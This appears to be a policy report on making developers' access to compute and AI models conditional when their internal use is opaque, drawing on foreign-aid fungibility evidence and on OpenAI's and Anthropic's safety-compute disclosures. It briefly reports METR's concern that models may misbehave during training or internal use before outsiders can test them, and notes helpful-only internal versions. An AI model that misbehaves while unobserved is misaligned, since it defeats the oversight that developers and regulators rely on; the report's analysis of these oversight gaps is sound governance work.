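# Conditional access to compute and AI capabilities when a developer's internal use cannot be verified

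## Why overseers control access when they cannot see use

Under conditional access, an AI developer keeps its supply of computing power, or its use of a powerful AI model, only while it meets stated conditions on its conduct. A developer might receive a shipment of chips, rented time in a data centre, or an account with another company's strongest model. Governments, chip sellers, cloud companies, charitable funders and AI companies all have reason to consider conditional access, because they know what they supply but usually cannot check how the developer uses it. An overseer is anyone who grants or withholds such access and cares how the recipient uses it.

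Compute is computing power, most of which comes from specialised AI chips. Developers use it to train, study and run models, and an overseer will mostly want to distinguish three uses: capability research, which makes models able to do more; safety research, which looks for ways models misbehave and ways to prevent it; and serving customers, which means running a finished model to answer their requests (inference). Much the same chips can do all of this, so a developer may be able to switch a cluster from one use to another without new equipment and, unless an agreement requires it, without anyone's permission.

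### What happens inside a developer

Most of an AI developer's research compute seems to produce nothing that an outsider could buy or test, and companies rarely publish how they divide it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final training runs behind released models took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The figures were 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong. The rest went on work such as experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. The estimates cover only three companies and rest on assumed chip prices and utilisation rates.

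AI companies also use their own models internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. This can start long before a release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally and tested its safety for about six months before the public launch, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company announced the model on 7 April, and then released it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners.

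Employees use these models to write code, run experiments, generate training data and evaluate other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) calls such tasks privileged because they shape the developer's later research and infrastructure. Companies often do this work with fewer safeguards than they apply to customers, sometimes using "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. A strong model can therefore speed up the development of its successor before anyone outside the company knows the first model exists. METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems, raised this worry in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), and pointed out that testing before release does nothing to catch a model that misbehaves during training or while the company's own staff are using it.

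Opaque internal use is any use of compute or models inside a developer that outsiders cannot observe or confirm. Opacity is a matter of degree. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from internal use about every three months. But Kwon and Casper note that the law does not require developers to share the underlying test data and gives the state no independent way to check the summaries. They contrast this with nuclear power, where the US regulator keeps inspectors on site. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal systems, presents its account of those systems as speculative because so little outside evidence was available.

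Developers have commercial reasons for not disclosing their internal use. Compute allocation figures could alert rivals to a new training run well before any release, and a visible shift towards internal use could push rivals to speed up their own research. Charnock and colleagues think developers could meet most of these concerns by publishing rough summaries and giving the details to regulators or auditors in confidence. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic began to report how much of its research AI performs, how well its staff oversee AI agents and how it allocates compute. It also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. This would make Anthropic much less opaque for as long as it chose to keep the arrangement.

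### Free, restricted and conditional access

An overseer who has decided to help a developer can do so in three broad ways. An unconditional grant sets no limit on use, as when a foundation pays for a year of cloud time. A project-specific restriction limits the help to one project, as when a national laboratory awards chip time only for a weather model. Conditional access lasts only while the developer meets certain terms, as when a cloud company rents out a cluster on terms that end the lease if the tenant turns away outside safety evaluators.

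The foundation relies entirely on its choice of recipient. The laboratory's rule covers only the chips it awards, which the developer must use for the weather model, while it may use its other chips as it likes. If the developer would have built the weather model anyway, the award frees its own chips for other work, because compute is fungible. The cloud company's terms apply to the developer itself, so they can cover work done on chips the company did not supply. These terms will have little effect unless the company can tell whether the developer has kept them and is willing to lose the developer as a customer if it has not.

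When an overseer can see little of a developer's internal use, much depends on what triggers the withdrawal of access. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a scheme in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider checks for that notification before opening a large cluster. The provider can easily confirm that the developer filed a notice, but cannot tell from that whether the notice was accurate or complete.

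The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes a trigger closer to the danger, the automation of AI research. Once automation passed a set threshold, policy would reward developers for moving resources away from the risky activities, perhaps to inference, new applications, or research that makes further automation safer. This is the right trigger, but the automation happens inside the company, and for now overseers must rely mainly on the developer's own account of it.

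### Why chips are easier to control than models

Overseers focus on compute because it is easier to control than other inputs to AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) attributes this to four properties: compute can be detected, withheld and measured, and its supply chain is highly concentrated.

Large AI computing sites are relatively easy to detect, but finding one does not reveal which models are running there. Training or serving advanced models at scale takes thousands of chips, in buildings that can cover several football fields. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a yardstick, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking. An operator might hide such a site underground or inside another industrial plant, though Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer where anyone had done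 so.

Compute is excludable, meaning whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. One user's work also takes up capacity that no one else can use at the same time. Ideas and data are different because anyone who has a copy can make another. In the 1970s, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm.

Compute can also be counted, unlike the talent of a research team. An inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) compares different makes of chip by their peak speed relative to the H100. On that measure, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal about 2.3 million H100s.

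Finally, the supply of AI chips is concentrated. In the figures that Sastry and colleagues gathered for early 2024, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depended on lithography machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. Nvidia held over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. A rule that binds a handful of companies can reach most of the world's supply. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that this is the most likely of the four properties to weaken, because high prices and export controls give other countries and companies a reason to build their own supply.

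All four properties describe hardware, so an overseer can learn from them where the chips are, how many there are and who can be shut out, but not what the chips are being used for.

If a developer hands over a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the recipient can copy them and run them on fairly modest equipment, and nobody can reliably take them back. Sastry and colleagues accordingly rate trained models low for detectability and quantifiability, and compute high for both. For this reason, companies that worry about misuse usually keep the weights and sell access to the model instead. The provider runs the model on its own machines, meters and logs customers' queries, and can close their accounts.

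The log does not record what the customer does with the answers. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic could count the exchanges on its own systems, but the training that used them would take place elsewhere. Closing an account prevents further queries, but the customer keeps the answers it already has. Withdrawing compute has a milder form of this weakness, because a developer that loses a cluster keeps the models it trained there but must find other chips to run them on.

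### Who, how much and what for

A condition on access can limit who uses a resource, how much of it they get or what they use it for. Each of these is harder to check than the one before, so the choice among them largely decides whether anyone can enforce the condition.

A supplier can check a customer's identity using evidence from outside the computer. It can ask for company records, trace the owners and see who pays the bill, as banks already do under anti-money-laundering rules. A determined customer can still work through a front company or, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns, rent capacity in another jurisdiction, but these are familiar forms of evasion and investigators have established methods for dealing with them.

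Any one supplier can easily measure how much compute it provides to a developer, because cloud companies often bill by the chip-hour. A developer's total is harder to measure. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, and the companies that rent out capacity to AI developers include Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, each of which can measure only what it supplies. Epoch AI has to estimate the totals from company disclosures, press reports, power capacity and spending, and it publishes them with wide ranges. The amount of compute is also an imperfect measure of danger. A limit on the size of a single training run would not cover most of the experimental work that Denain and Wu found in research budgets, and better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute every year.

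Most overseers care about what compute is used for, and that is the hardest thing to establish. A chip receives a long stream of very simple instructions, and it is difficult to infer a purpose from them. Some broad differences are visible from outside. A cluster that serves customers must constantly exchange traffic with the internet, while one that trains a model usually reads data stored locally. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) judge that cloud providers could probably tell these types of work apart using information they already hold. But without access to a customer's code and data, providers could not learn what data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test.

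Even an overseer who could see everything might be unable to tell whether a given experiment was safety research. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product. Anthropic faced this problem when it classified its own research compute. It counted compute that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Business Times. That convention is cautious, and Anthropic needed one even though it could see all of its own work. An outside overseer who makes access depend on "safety use" would have to settle the same borderline cases with far less information, while the recipient would have an interest in the answer.

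Overseers can be tempted to set conditions on who gets access and how much they get, hoping to influence what they use it for. A rule that only a named company may use a cluster is simple to enforce, but it does not limit what that company does there.

How far an overseer can go beyond this depends partly on what it still controls once access has begun. SpaceX, which leases its Colossus data centre to Anthropic, keeps the building and the machines, as do governments that award time on public supercomputers. The United States government has less control when it lets American firms sell AI chips to the Gulf states or to China in return for assurances about their use. The buyer then possesses the chips and can exclude others from them, so Washington can apply pressure only through the next shipment and any checks it wrote into the sale. When a foreign customer instead rents chips remotely, the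 data centre's operator can cut off access, and a government that wants to do so has to work through the operator. OpenAI and Anthropic both receive and grant access. They depend on compute from other companies, divide it among their own research teams, and decide which outsiders may use their strongest models.

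## Grants to a recipient that can move its own resources: the model and the evidence from foreign aid

A developer that receives compute for one purpose can follow the terms exactly and still use most of the added capacity for something else, by moving its own compute away from that purpose. Economists studied this problem first in grants from central to local governments and then in foreign aid. They call it fungibility, the ease with which a granted resource frees the recipient's own resources for other uses. An overseer therefore needs to know a grant's additionality, which is how much more of the intended activity takes place than would have without the grant.

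Compute is easy to move between uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", which serves paying customers and the company's own research and internal work. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split, and it says that customers want more compute than it has. A company with more demand than compute will have another use for any chip that a grant frees.

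### How an earmark leaks

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute. It puts 6 per cent of whatever compute it has into safety research and the rest into capability research. Without any help, it uses 6 units for safety and 94 for capability. The next section explains the basis for the 6 per cent figure.

An overseer now gives the developer 5 units with no terms attached. The developer has 105 units and still spends 6 per cent of them on safety research, so safety research rises from 6 units to 6.3 and capability research rises from 94 to 98.7.

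The overseer might try to fix this by earmarking the 5 units for safety. The developer then runs safety research on all five, and an inspector who examined those chips would find nothing wrong. But the developer wants only 6.3 units of safety research in total, so it keeps 1.3 units of its own on safety and moves 4.7 from safety to capability. The totals are 6.3 for safety and 98.7 for capability, the same as without the earmark.

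An earmark binds once the grant exceeds what the developer would have spent on safety from its enlarged stock. For a grant of G units, that means G > 0.06 × (100 + G), or more than about 6.4 units. This threshold is high for a large company. Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. If 6 per cent of that went to safety, an earmarked gift of compute would have had to be worth more than about $570 million over those six months to make the company do anything it would not have done with an unrestricted gift.

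Above the threshold, earmarks increase safety research. If the overseer gives 20 units for safety, the developer moves all 6 of its own safety units to capability research and has no more to move. Safety research then gets 20 units and capability research gets 100. Safety has risen by 14 units, and the other 6 units of the grant have in effect gone to capability research. An unconditional grant of the same size would have left safety with 7.2 units and capability research with 112.8.

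The leak can never be larger than what the developer was already putting into the activity, so an overseer will get most from an earmark for work that the developer hardly does. If the developer had been putting 1 per cent of its resources into the chosen activity, an earmark would bind once the grant reached just over 1 unit. At 30 per cent, it would not bind until the grant reached about 43 units.

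These results depend on safety's fixed 6 per cent share. A developer that wanted exactly 6 units of safety research, however much compute it had, would divert even more of a grant to capability research. A grant of 5 would leave safety at 6 and raise capability to 99. A grant might instead give the safety team more influence inside the company, so that safety's share grew.

The example also assumes that all compute leaking from safety goes into capability research. Gan's model starts with 50 per cent of compute going to capability research, 5 per cent to safety and 45 per cent to customers. If a developer split 6 leaked units between the other two uses in those proportions, about 3.2 would go to capability research and 2.8 to customers. An overseer who fears faster progress more than better service would mind the 2.8 units much less.

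### Matching the developer's effort, or holding it in place

The overseer could instead match each unit that the developer puts into safety with one of its own. The developer would then give up only half a unit of its own compute for each unit of safety research. If it still commits 6 per cent of its own 100 units, it receives 6 more, and safety research doubles to 12 while capability stays at 94. An earmarked grant of the same 6 units would have given safety about 6.4 and capability 99.6. The match does better because the developer loses a matched unit for every unit of its own compute that it withdraws from safety.

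How much better depends on how the developer responds to the lower price. If it wants only 6 units of safety, it will cut its own contribution to 3, get 3 from the overseer and put the 3 it saves into capability.

A maintenance-of-effort rule addresses the problem more directly by requiring the recipient to keep its own safety spending at the earlier level and add the grant on top. With a floor of 6 units, a grant of 5 gives safety 11 and capability 94, so none of the grant ends up funding capability.

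| Terms | Overseer supplies | Safety | Capability | Share of the grant that adds to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grant | 0 | 6 | 94 | n/a |
| Unconditional grant | 5 | 6.3 | 98.7 | 6% |
| Grant earmarked for safety | 5 | 6.3 | 98.7 | 6% |
| Grant earmarked for safety | 20 | 20 | 100 | 70% |
| One-for-one match | 6 | 12 | 94 | 100% |
| Grant on top of a floor of 6 | 5 | 11 | 94 | 100% |

The two best rows both require the overseer to see how much of its own compute the developer spends on safety. Aid donors have the same difficulty. In *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid*, Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu (1998) say that a donor could in principle read a government's past budgets and require it to spend the aid on top of what it already spends, but they doubt that this works in practice. A government's revenue varies from year to year, so last year's spending is a poor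 guide to what it would have spent this year without the aid. Donors who do not coordinate lose track of one another's money, and some aid never passes through the recipient's budget.

These problems are worse with AI developers. Their compute grows quickly, so a floor fixed in units soon has no effect. If the developer in the example doubled its own compute to 200 units during the grant, it would choose to spend 12.3 units on safety, which is already more than a floor of 11 would require. A floor set as a share of compute would work better, since it would require 12 units plus the grant of 5. But the overseer would have to know the developer's total compute, which may be spread across several cloud companies.

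Overseers who don't coordinate could be fooled even by accurate figures. Two foundations might each give a developer 5 units for safety research on top of the same floor of 6, so the developer should run 16 units in total. If it runs 11 and reports that figure to both foundations, each will conclude that it has kept its word.

The developer can also get around the condition by relabelling its work. With a floor of 6 and a grant of 5, it has to show 11 units of safety research. Suppose it runs 6.3 units of work that anyone would call safety and adds 4.7 units of work on making its models follow instructions more reliably, which it would have done anyway to improve the product. It reports 11, but its real allocation is 6.3 units to safety and 98.7 to other work, the same as under the unconditional grant. It can do this without lying, by deciding every borderline case in its own favour. A matching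 grant strengthens the incentive to relabel, since each relabelled unit brings in another from the overseer.

The overlap between safety and capability research also makes it harder to fix safety's share in advance. In Gan's simulations, a regulator loses little by committing to a fixed share before it knows how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capability. In that case, both the loss from committing early and the set of feasible allocations change.

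### Where the aid money went

Economists can measure fungibility in foreign aid because governments publish their budgets. In the usual test, aid for schools is fully fungible if a dollar of it raises school spending by no more than a dollar of ordinary revenue would. If school spending rises by the whole dollar, none of the aid was diverted to other uses.

*Is Foreign Aid Fungible?* (Pack and Pack, 1990) ran a test of this sort on Indonesia, using models developed for grants between levels of government in the United States. It found that Indonesia spent aid largely as the donors intended, and that it did not cut its own tax effort in response or divert the money to current spending outside development.

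Three years later, in *Foreign Aid and the Question of Fungibility* (1993), the same two economists asked the same question about the Dominican Republic and reached the opposite conclusion, that the fungibility of aid had thwarted the donors' intentions. So even within one research programme the outcome depended on the recipient, and an overseer who knew only the terms of the grant could not have predicted it.

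Economists have disputed the Indonesian result too. Sugema and Chowdhury (2005), in *Aid and fiscal behaviour in Indonesia*, found that project aid, which by definition is for development, also raised routine government spending, and they took this as a sign that the aid was fungible. They also found that aid came in mainly to fill budget gaps. Because it arrived in years when the government was short of money, it is hard to estimate what the government would have spent without it.

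Looking for a more general answer, Feyzioglu and colleagues used annual data from 1971 to 1990 to study how government spending changed with aid, in total and by sector. Nobody had sector figures for grants, so they used concessionary loans, which have easier terms than market loans. For 14 countries, they could compare how a dollar lent for a sector affected spending there with how a dollar of the government's other resources did.

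Aid was least fungible in transport and communication. A dollar of loans for that sector raised spending on it by 92 cents, which was statistically indistinguishable from the full dollar, while a dollar of other resources raised it by 10 cents. A dollar of energy loans raised energy spending by only 36 cents, and agricultural loans had no detectable effect on agricultural spending. The study reports that education loans were fungible too, but the evidence is thin. One of its joint estimates put the fungible share of education loans at about minus 3 and another at about 1.6, when the true share must lie between zero and one. The results for health were inconclusive. Donors had worried most that aid was paying for armies, but the data did not support that.

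The question for overseers is why the transport loans added to transport spending instead of replacing the government's own money. Feyzioglu and colleagues offer two tentative reasons. Lenders to this sector often required matching, with the government financing a large part of the project itself. Transport projects are also lumpy, meaning hard to divide into smaller parts, so a government has little room to trim its own contribution. In the worked example's terms, a loan for a whole railway is an earmark larger than the recipient's earlier spending, so the recipient cannot offset all of it by cutting that spending. Lumpiness is unlikely to be the full explanation, because power stations are lumpy too and energy took a slightly larger share of lending than transport did. Matching seems the better explanation, and it also fits their finding that concessionary loans raised total spending by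 more than aid in general did.

Even the effect of aid on total government spending depended on the sample. In the 14 countries, an extra dollar of aid raised spending by 95 cents, so hardly any of it went on tax cuts. In a wider set of 38 countries, the figure was 33 cents. *What Does Aid to Africa Finance?*, by Devarajan, Rajkumar and Swaroop, reports 90 cents for African countries and partial leakage between sectors, much as Feyzioglu and colleagues found.

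The most serious objection to the sector results concerns aid that never enters the recipient's budget. If a donor pays foreign trainers directly to work in a country's schools, aid to education rises but the government's recorded spending on education does not. A test that includes the trainers as aid will count this as a diversion, although the government may not have moved any money. Van de Sijpe (2013), in another paper titled *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?*, separated aid inside the budget from aid outside it for education and health. He used technical cooperation, the largest component of aid to both sectors, as a proxy for aid outside the budget. It displaced at most a small amount of the recipients' own spending, and his estimates of fungibility were lower than those of many earlier studies.

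His result suggests that an overseer who wants more safety research could also pay outside researchers to do it on machines the developer does not control. The developer could still respond by doing less of this research itself, but it would have no donated chips to reassign.

### Extra compute in a race

The aid studies assumed that schools benefit from more money. But extra compute could reach safety research and still make a disaster more likely, because the developer's models become more capable at the same time.

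Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study this in a model of a race. Each developer buys compute at a set price and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance. Compute used for performance, X_p, produces performance p = B × X_p^β. Compute used for safety, X_s, produces safety s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ), where s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster. α and β determine how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and θ determines how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. A and B are the developer's productivity in safety and performance work, respectively.

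If a developer scales up both uses of compute by a factor c, its safety is multiplied by c^(α − θβ), so more compute makes it safer only when α is greater than θβ. Correspondingly, Jensen and colleagues find that among identical competitors, more expensive compute improves safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

In their main illustration α and β are both 0.5, so the dividing line is at θ = 1. The unconditional grant in the worked example raised both safety and capability compute by 5 per cent. That would improve the odds of avoiding disaster by about 1 per cent if θ were 0.5, but worsen them by about 2 per cent if θ were 2, even though the developer would be doing more safety research. The calculation leaves out how rivals would respond in a race.

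Jensen and colleagues then let the overseer charge developers different prices, for example by subsidising one of them. A small subsidy can raise the chance of disaster, but a very large subsidy to a single developer can make it as low as the overseer wants, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can use its cheap compute for safety. The result for large subsidies assumes that the winner's prize is fixed. Real developers earn more from better models even when no rival is close behind, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the result would not strictly hold if performance were valuable in itself.

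The model only partly supports overseers' common hope that picking a responsible recipient will solve the whole problem. When safety gets much harder as performance rises, it is usually better to subsidise the more productive developer than its weaker rival, though if the subsidy is modest, giving it to neither can be better still. Subsidising a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its competitors tends to help when only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If the difference is slight, the subsidy often hurts.

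The definition of "takes safety seriously" also matters. Jensen and colleagues mainly mean a developer that believes safety is hard to achieve. When they instead mean one that believes a disaster would be very harmful, subsidising the less worried competitor is better under many assumptions, because the worried developer will keep most of its safety spending under pressure, while the less worried one cuts corners on safety unless it has a comfortable lead.

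Jensen and colleagues could not prove most of their claims, so they used a computer to solve the model at many settings and accepted a claim if it held at all of them. Nobody has measured θ for real AI systems, and whether a gift of compute raises or lowers safety depends on its value. The model does show that an unconditional gift of compute can reduce safety under fairly ordinary assumptions.

The overseer in the model can set the price of compute but cannot control how developers use it. Jensen and colleagues leave to future work a contract in which a developer commits to a certain level of safety in return for cheaper compute.

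### When continued access depends on conduct

Feyzioglu and colleagues similarly advised donors to link aid to the recipient's whole public spending programme and to worry less about any one project, because governments can move money between projects.

An overseer of compute can do the same by setting terms for the developer as a whole, so that the developer cannot escape them by moving work from one cluster to another. Compliance then depends on whether keeping the terms is in the developer's interest.

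A developer that breaks the terms gains something, say 10 units of value. If the overseer finds out and withdraws access, the developer loses whatever the access was worth to it beyond its next best source. It will comply when

chance of detection × value of access over the next best source > gain from breaking the terms.

If the access is worth 40 more than the next best source, the developer complies as long as the chance of detection is above 25 per cent. If a new supplier reduces that advantage to 20, the chance has to be above 50 per cent. If the advantage falls below 10, even certain detection won't make the developer comply.

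The value in this condition is how much more the compute is worth to the developer than its best alternative. A developer that relies entirely on rented clusters may still not care about losing a particular one if another provider would accept it as a customer next month at the same price. An overseer that wants influence therefore has reason to care what competing providers offer and on what terms.

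If the overseer wrongly cuts off 10 per cent of compliant developers, complying protects them less, and the chance of catching a real breach has to rise from 25 to 35 per cent to keep the incentive to comply as strong.

Timing also weakens the threat of withdrawing access. The gain from a breach, such as a finished model, comes at once and the developer may keep it for good, whereas the loss of access comes later. A developer that thinks it is a few months from a decisive lead may care little about losing next year's compute.

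The threat also depends on whether the overseer will really withdraw access. If it acts on only half of the breaches it finds, the developer discounts the threat by half. With access worth 40, the overseer then needs to detect more than 50 per cent of breaches to deter them. With access worth 20, even certain detection would only leave the developer indifferent between complying and breaching.

### Donors who paid anyway

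Foreign aid offers a long record on this last point, much of it from structural adjustment programmes, in which lenders and donors provided money in return for economic reforms. Villanger (2003) cites several studies published between 1989 and 2000 that found that such conditions fail, and asks why. The recipients depended heavily on the money and faced losing it if they did not comply, so by the reasoning above they should have complied.

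Svensson (2006), in *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, draws on his own earlier data from 200 adjustment programmes. He found that, during the period when recipients should have been reforming, donors paid out about the same share of the promised money to governments that reformed as to governments that did not.

Svensson traces this to how aid agencies work. Parliament or head office allocates money to a country or project first, and officials decide on payment later. By then the money usually has no other use, so withholding it saves the agency nothing. Unspent funds also look bad and may lead to a smaller allocation next year. At Sida, the Swedish aid agency, many country departments made as much as 40 per cent of the year's payments in the last two months of the budget cycle. Only 2 per cent of the Sida staff interviewed said promotion depended on how well their past projects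 had performed.

In another paper, Svensson set out a deeper version of the problem, which is that the standard aid contract is not time-consistent. Before the reforms, a donor wants to threaten to withhold aid. But if the recipient fails to reform, the poverty that the aid was meant to relieve remains, and the donor would rather pay than carry out the threat. A recipient that understands this has no reason to take the threat seriously.

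In *Why conditional aid does not work* (2003), Svensson proposes that donors commit aid to a group of countries and divide it according to their relative performance. Money withheld from one country then goes to another, so the donor is no longer under pressure to give in to avoid leaving the money unspent. Comparing countries also helps the donor see which are trying, since a drought or a fall in export prices would hit several of them together.

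A cloud company or a government could set aside a pool of compute for several AI developers and divide it by conduct in much the same way. Developers that kept the terms would receive the shares of those that did not, so no compute would sit idle. However, there are only a handful of leading developers, and each might prefer a tacit agreement with the others to competing for shares. Reallocating one developer's compute would also speed up its rivals, and the race model gives reasons to be careful about that.

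Svensson calls his figures preliminary, and a missing correlation does not establish why each donor paid. Morrissey (2002), in *Recipient Governments' Willingness and Ability to Meet Aid Conditionality*, reads the record less bleakly. He agrees that conditions will not produce lasting reform in a country that does not want it, but argues that aid and its conditions have had some beneficial influence on the policies that governments chose. If he is right, conditions can influence an undecided recipient, but overseers should expect less from them with one that has already decided.

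A later review for Sweden's Expert Group for Aid Studies (2023) remains sceptical about economic conditions and finds the evidence on political ones ambiguous. It also finds that competition from new donors has made conditions less effective. The compliance condition explains this, because a government that can borrow elsewhere values the original donor's money less and so has less to lose if the donor withdraws it.

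### Where the comparison with aid breaks down

Developers can probably move compute more easily than governments can move money. A finance ministry works through annual budgets and has to bargain with other ministries and a parliament, while a company can reassign a cluster in an afternoon. This suggests that small earmarks on compute will leak at least as much as sector aid did. Some hardware is less flexible, and Gan quotes Anthropic's warning that it could be left with leased infrastructure that does not suit its needs. But an overseer should not count on that to stop a developer from shifting its own compute in response to a grant.

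Nobody can yet check this, because there is no equivalent of government accounts for AI developers. The aid studies relied on many years of spending figures, broken down by sector, that governments report to international bodies. Anthropic has decided to start publishing how it allocates its compute, which could eventually provide similar data for one company.

Donors could also mostly see whether governments met aid conditions. Cutting a subsidy or floating a currency is public knowledge, so conditions failed largely because of how donors responded to breaches. Overseers of AI developers have to detect breaches as well, so even the poor record of aid conditions may be too optimistic a guide for them.

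An overseer can be in a better position than a donor, though. Svensson's donors paid because they had nowhere else to send the money. While compute is scarce, a cloud company that cuts off a developer can rent the same machines to another, perhaps at a higher price, so its threat is more believable than a donor's. This advantage disappears if the supplier depends on one large customer, or if the overseer is a government that wants its own country's developer to win.

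Foreign aid and compute grants differ most in the effects of leakage. Feyzioglu and colleagues note that aid that ends up as tax relief may do considerable good, because taxes in poor countries are often very distorting. A government that spends school aid on roads still gets the roads, and they don't make its schools worse. A developer that moves compute from safety to capability research may make its remaining safety work less effective, because a more capable system can be harder to make safe. For overseers with that worry, each leaked unit of compute does harm in two ways, by reducing safety research and by producing a stronger model that needs more of it.

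## Safety compute at OpenAI and Anthropic: pledges, estimates and proposed minimum shares

An overseer can stop a developer from using a grant to replace its own safety spending only if it knows what the developer was already spending. Outsiders have little information about this spending at the two leading American developers. OpenAI made a public promise in 2023, which people close to the work say it never kept. Anthropic published an estimate in September 2026 that covers one week.

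### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, which was to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist of OpenAI, and the researcher Jan Leike. In May 2024 both men left within days of each other, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 members.

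Six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never received anything close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The team's compute came from a regular budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budget rounds, but the sources said that senior managers routinely turned the team down. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

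Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike had said much the same under his own name when he resigned, writing that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, replied that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work to match each new model. The parts of their reply that Kahn quotes do not mention the 20 per cent. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and staff forced the board to take him back, but one said it had been there from the start.

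The promise was also too vague to test. One source told Kahn that OpenAI never set clear metrics for the 20 per cent. The team did not know whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

These readings have very different consequences, because the promise fixed its base at July 2023 while OpenAI went on adding compute. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units that month and its stock doubled every year, a growth rate chosen only for illustration. The team's share of all OpenAI's compute would then have been:

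| Reading of the promise | Year 1 (100 units) | Year 2 (200) | Year 3 (400) | Year 4 (800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 1 unit a year, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

OpenAI broke its promise within a year on the first reading. On the last reading, a team that got 1 per cent in 2024 was still on schedule, and nobody could have shown that OpenAI had missed its target until the fourth year ended in July 2027. That defence became hard to believe once OpenAI disbanded the team, although the company could still argue that its other safety work counted towards the effort.

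A cloud company that wanted to make OpenAI's access depend on the promise would have needed a contract defining the total compute the share was measured against, the amount due each year and the teams whose work counted. It would also have needed a way to check OpenAI's internal use. The public learned what happened only because staff spoke anonymously to a reporter. They feared losing their jobs or their vested equity, which OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back from former employees who criticised it. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced those terms and was changing them.

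### Anthropic's estimate of 6 per cent

Anthropic has made no comparable promise about future compute, but in September 2026 it estimated that about 6 per cent of the compute it used for AI research went to safety work. The sample covered 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Gan notes that the estimate relies on best-effort labels.

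A single week may be unrepresentative. If Anthropic does most of its safety testing just before releasing a model, a sample from one of those weeks would show a much higher safety share than one from the middle of a long training run.

How work is labelled could matter even more. Anthropic counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability work. If such work took up 10 per cent of research compute, counting it as safety would raise the safety share from 6 per cent to 16 per cent.

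News reports also disagree about what Anthropic measured. Reuters reported that the safety share rose to 12 per cent for research carried out by AI itself. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, says that between 6 and 12 per cent of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. EconoTimes reported that AI-driven research made up 12 per cent of all research compute, which would not be a measure of safety work. The Reuters and Bloomberg reading is probably better, since both connect the 12 per cent with safety. It would mean that the safety share of compute is twice as high for research by Anthropic's AI agents as for its research overall. If a contract used the same wording, lawyers could dispute its meaning too.

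A compute share also measures only inputs, so a developer could hold safety at 6 per cent of compute while its safety research fell further behind its capability research each year. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that existing data, mostly from capability tests, may not show whether automated research speeds up capability more than safety. They propose that companies track how automation affects progress and human oversight, along with measures of its extent such as capital's share of research spending.

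### The accounts in Anthropic's share-sale filing

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement that the company filed on 26 October ahead of a planned sale of shares, gives outsiders a second view of the same compute. American law makes companies liable for material misstatements in such filings, so the spending totals deserve more trust than figures in a blog post. Tom's Hardware used the filing to divide up Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs, estimating the last two lines itself:

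| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
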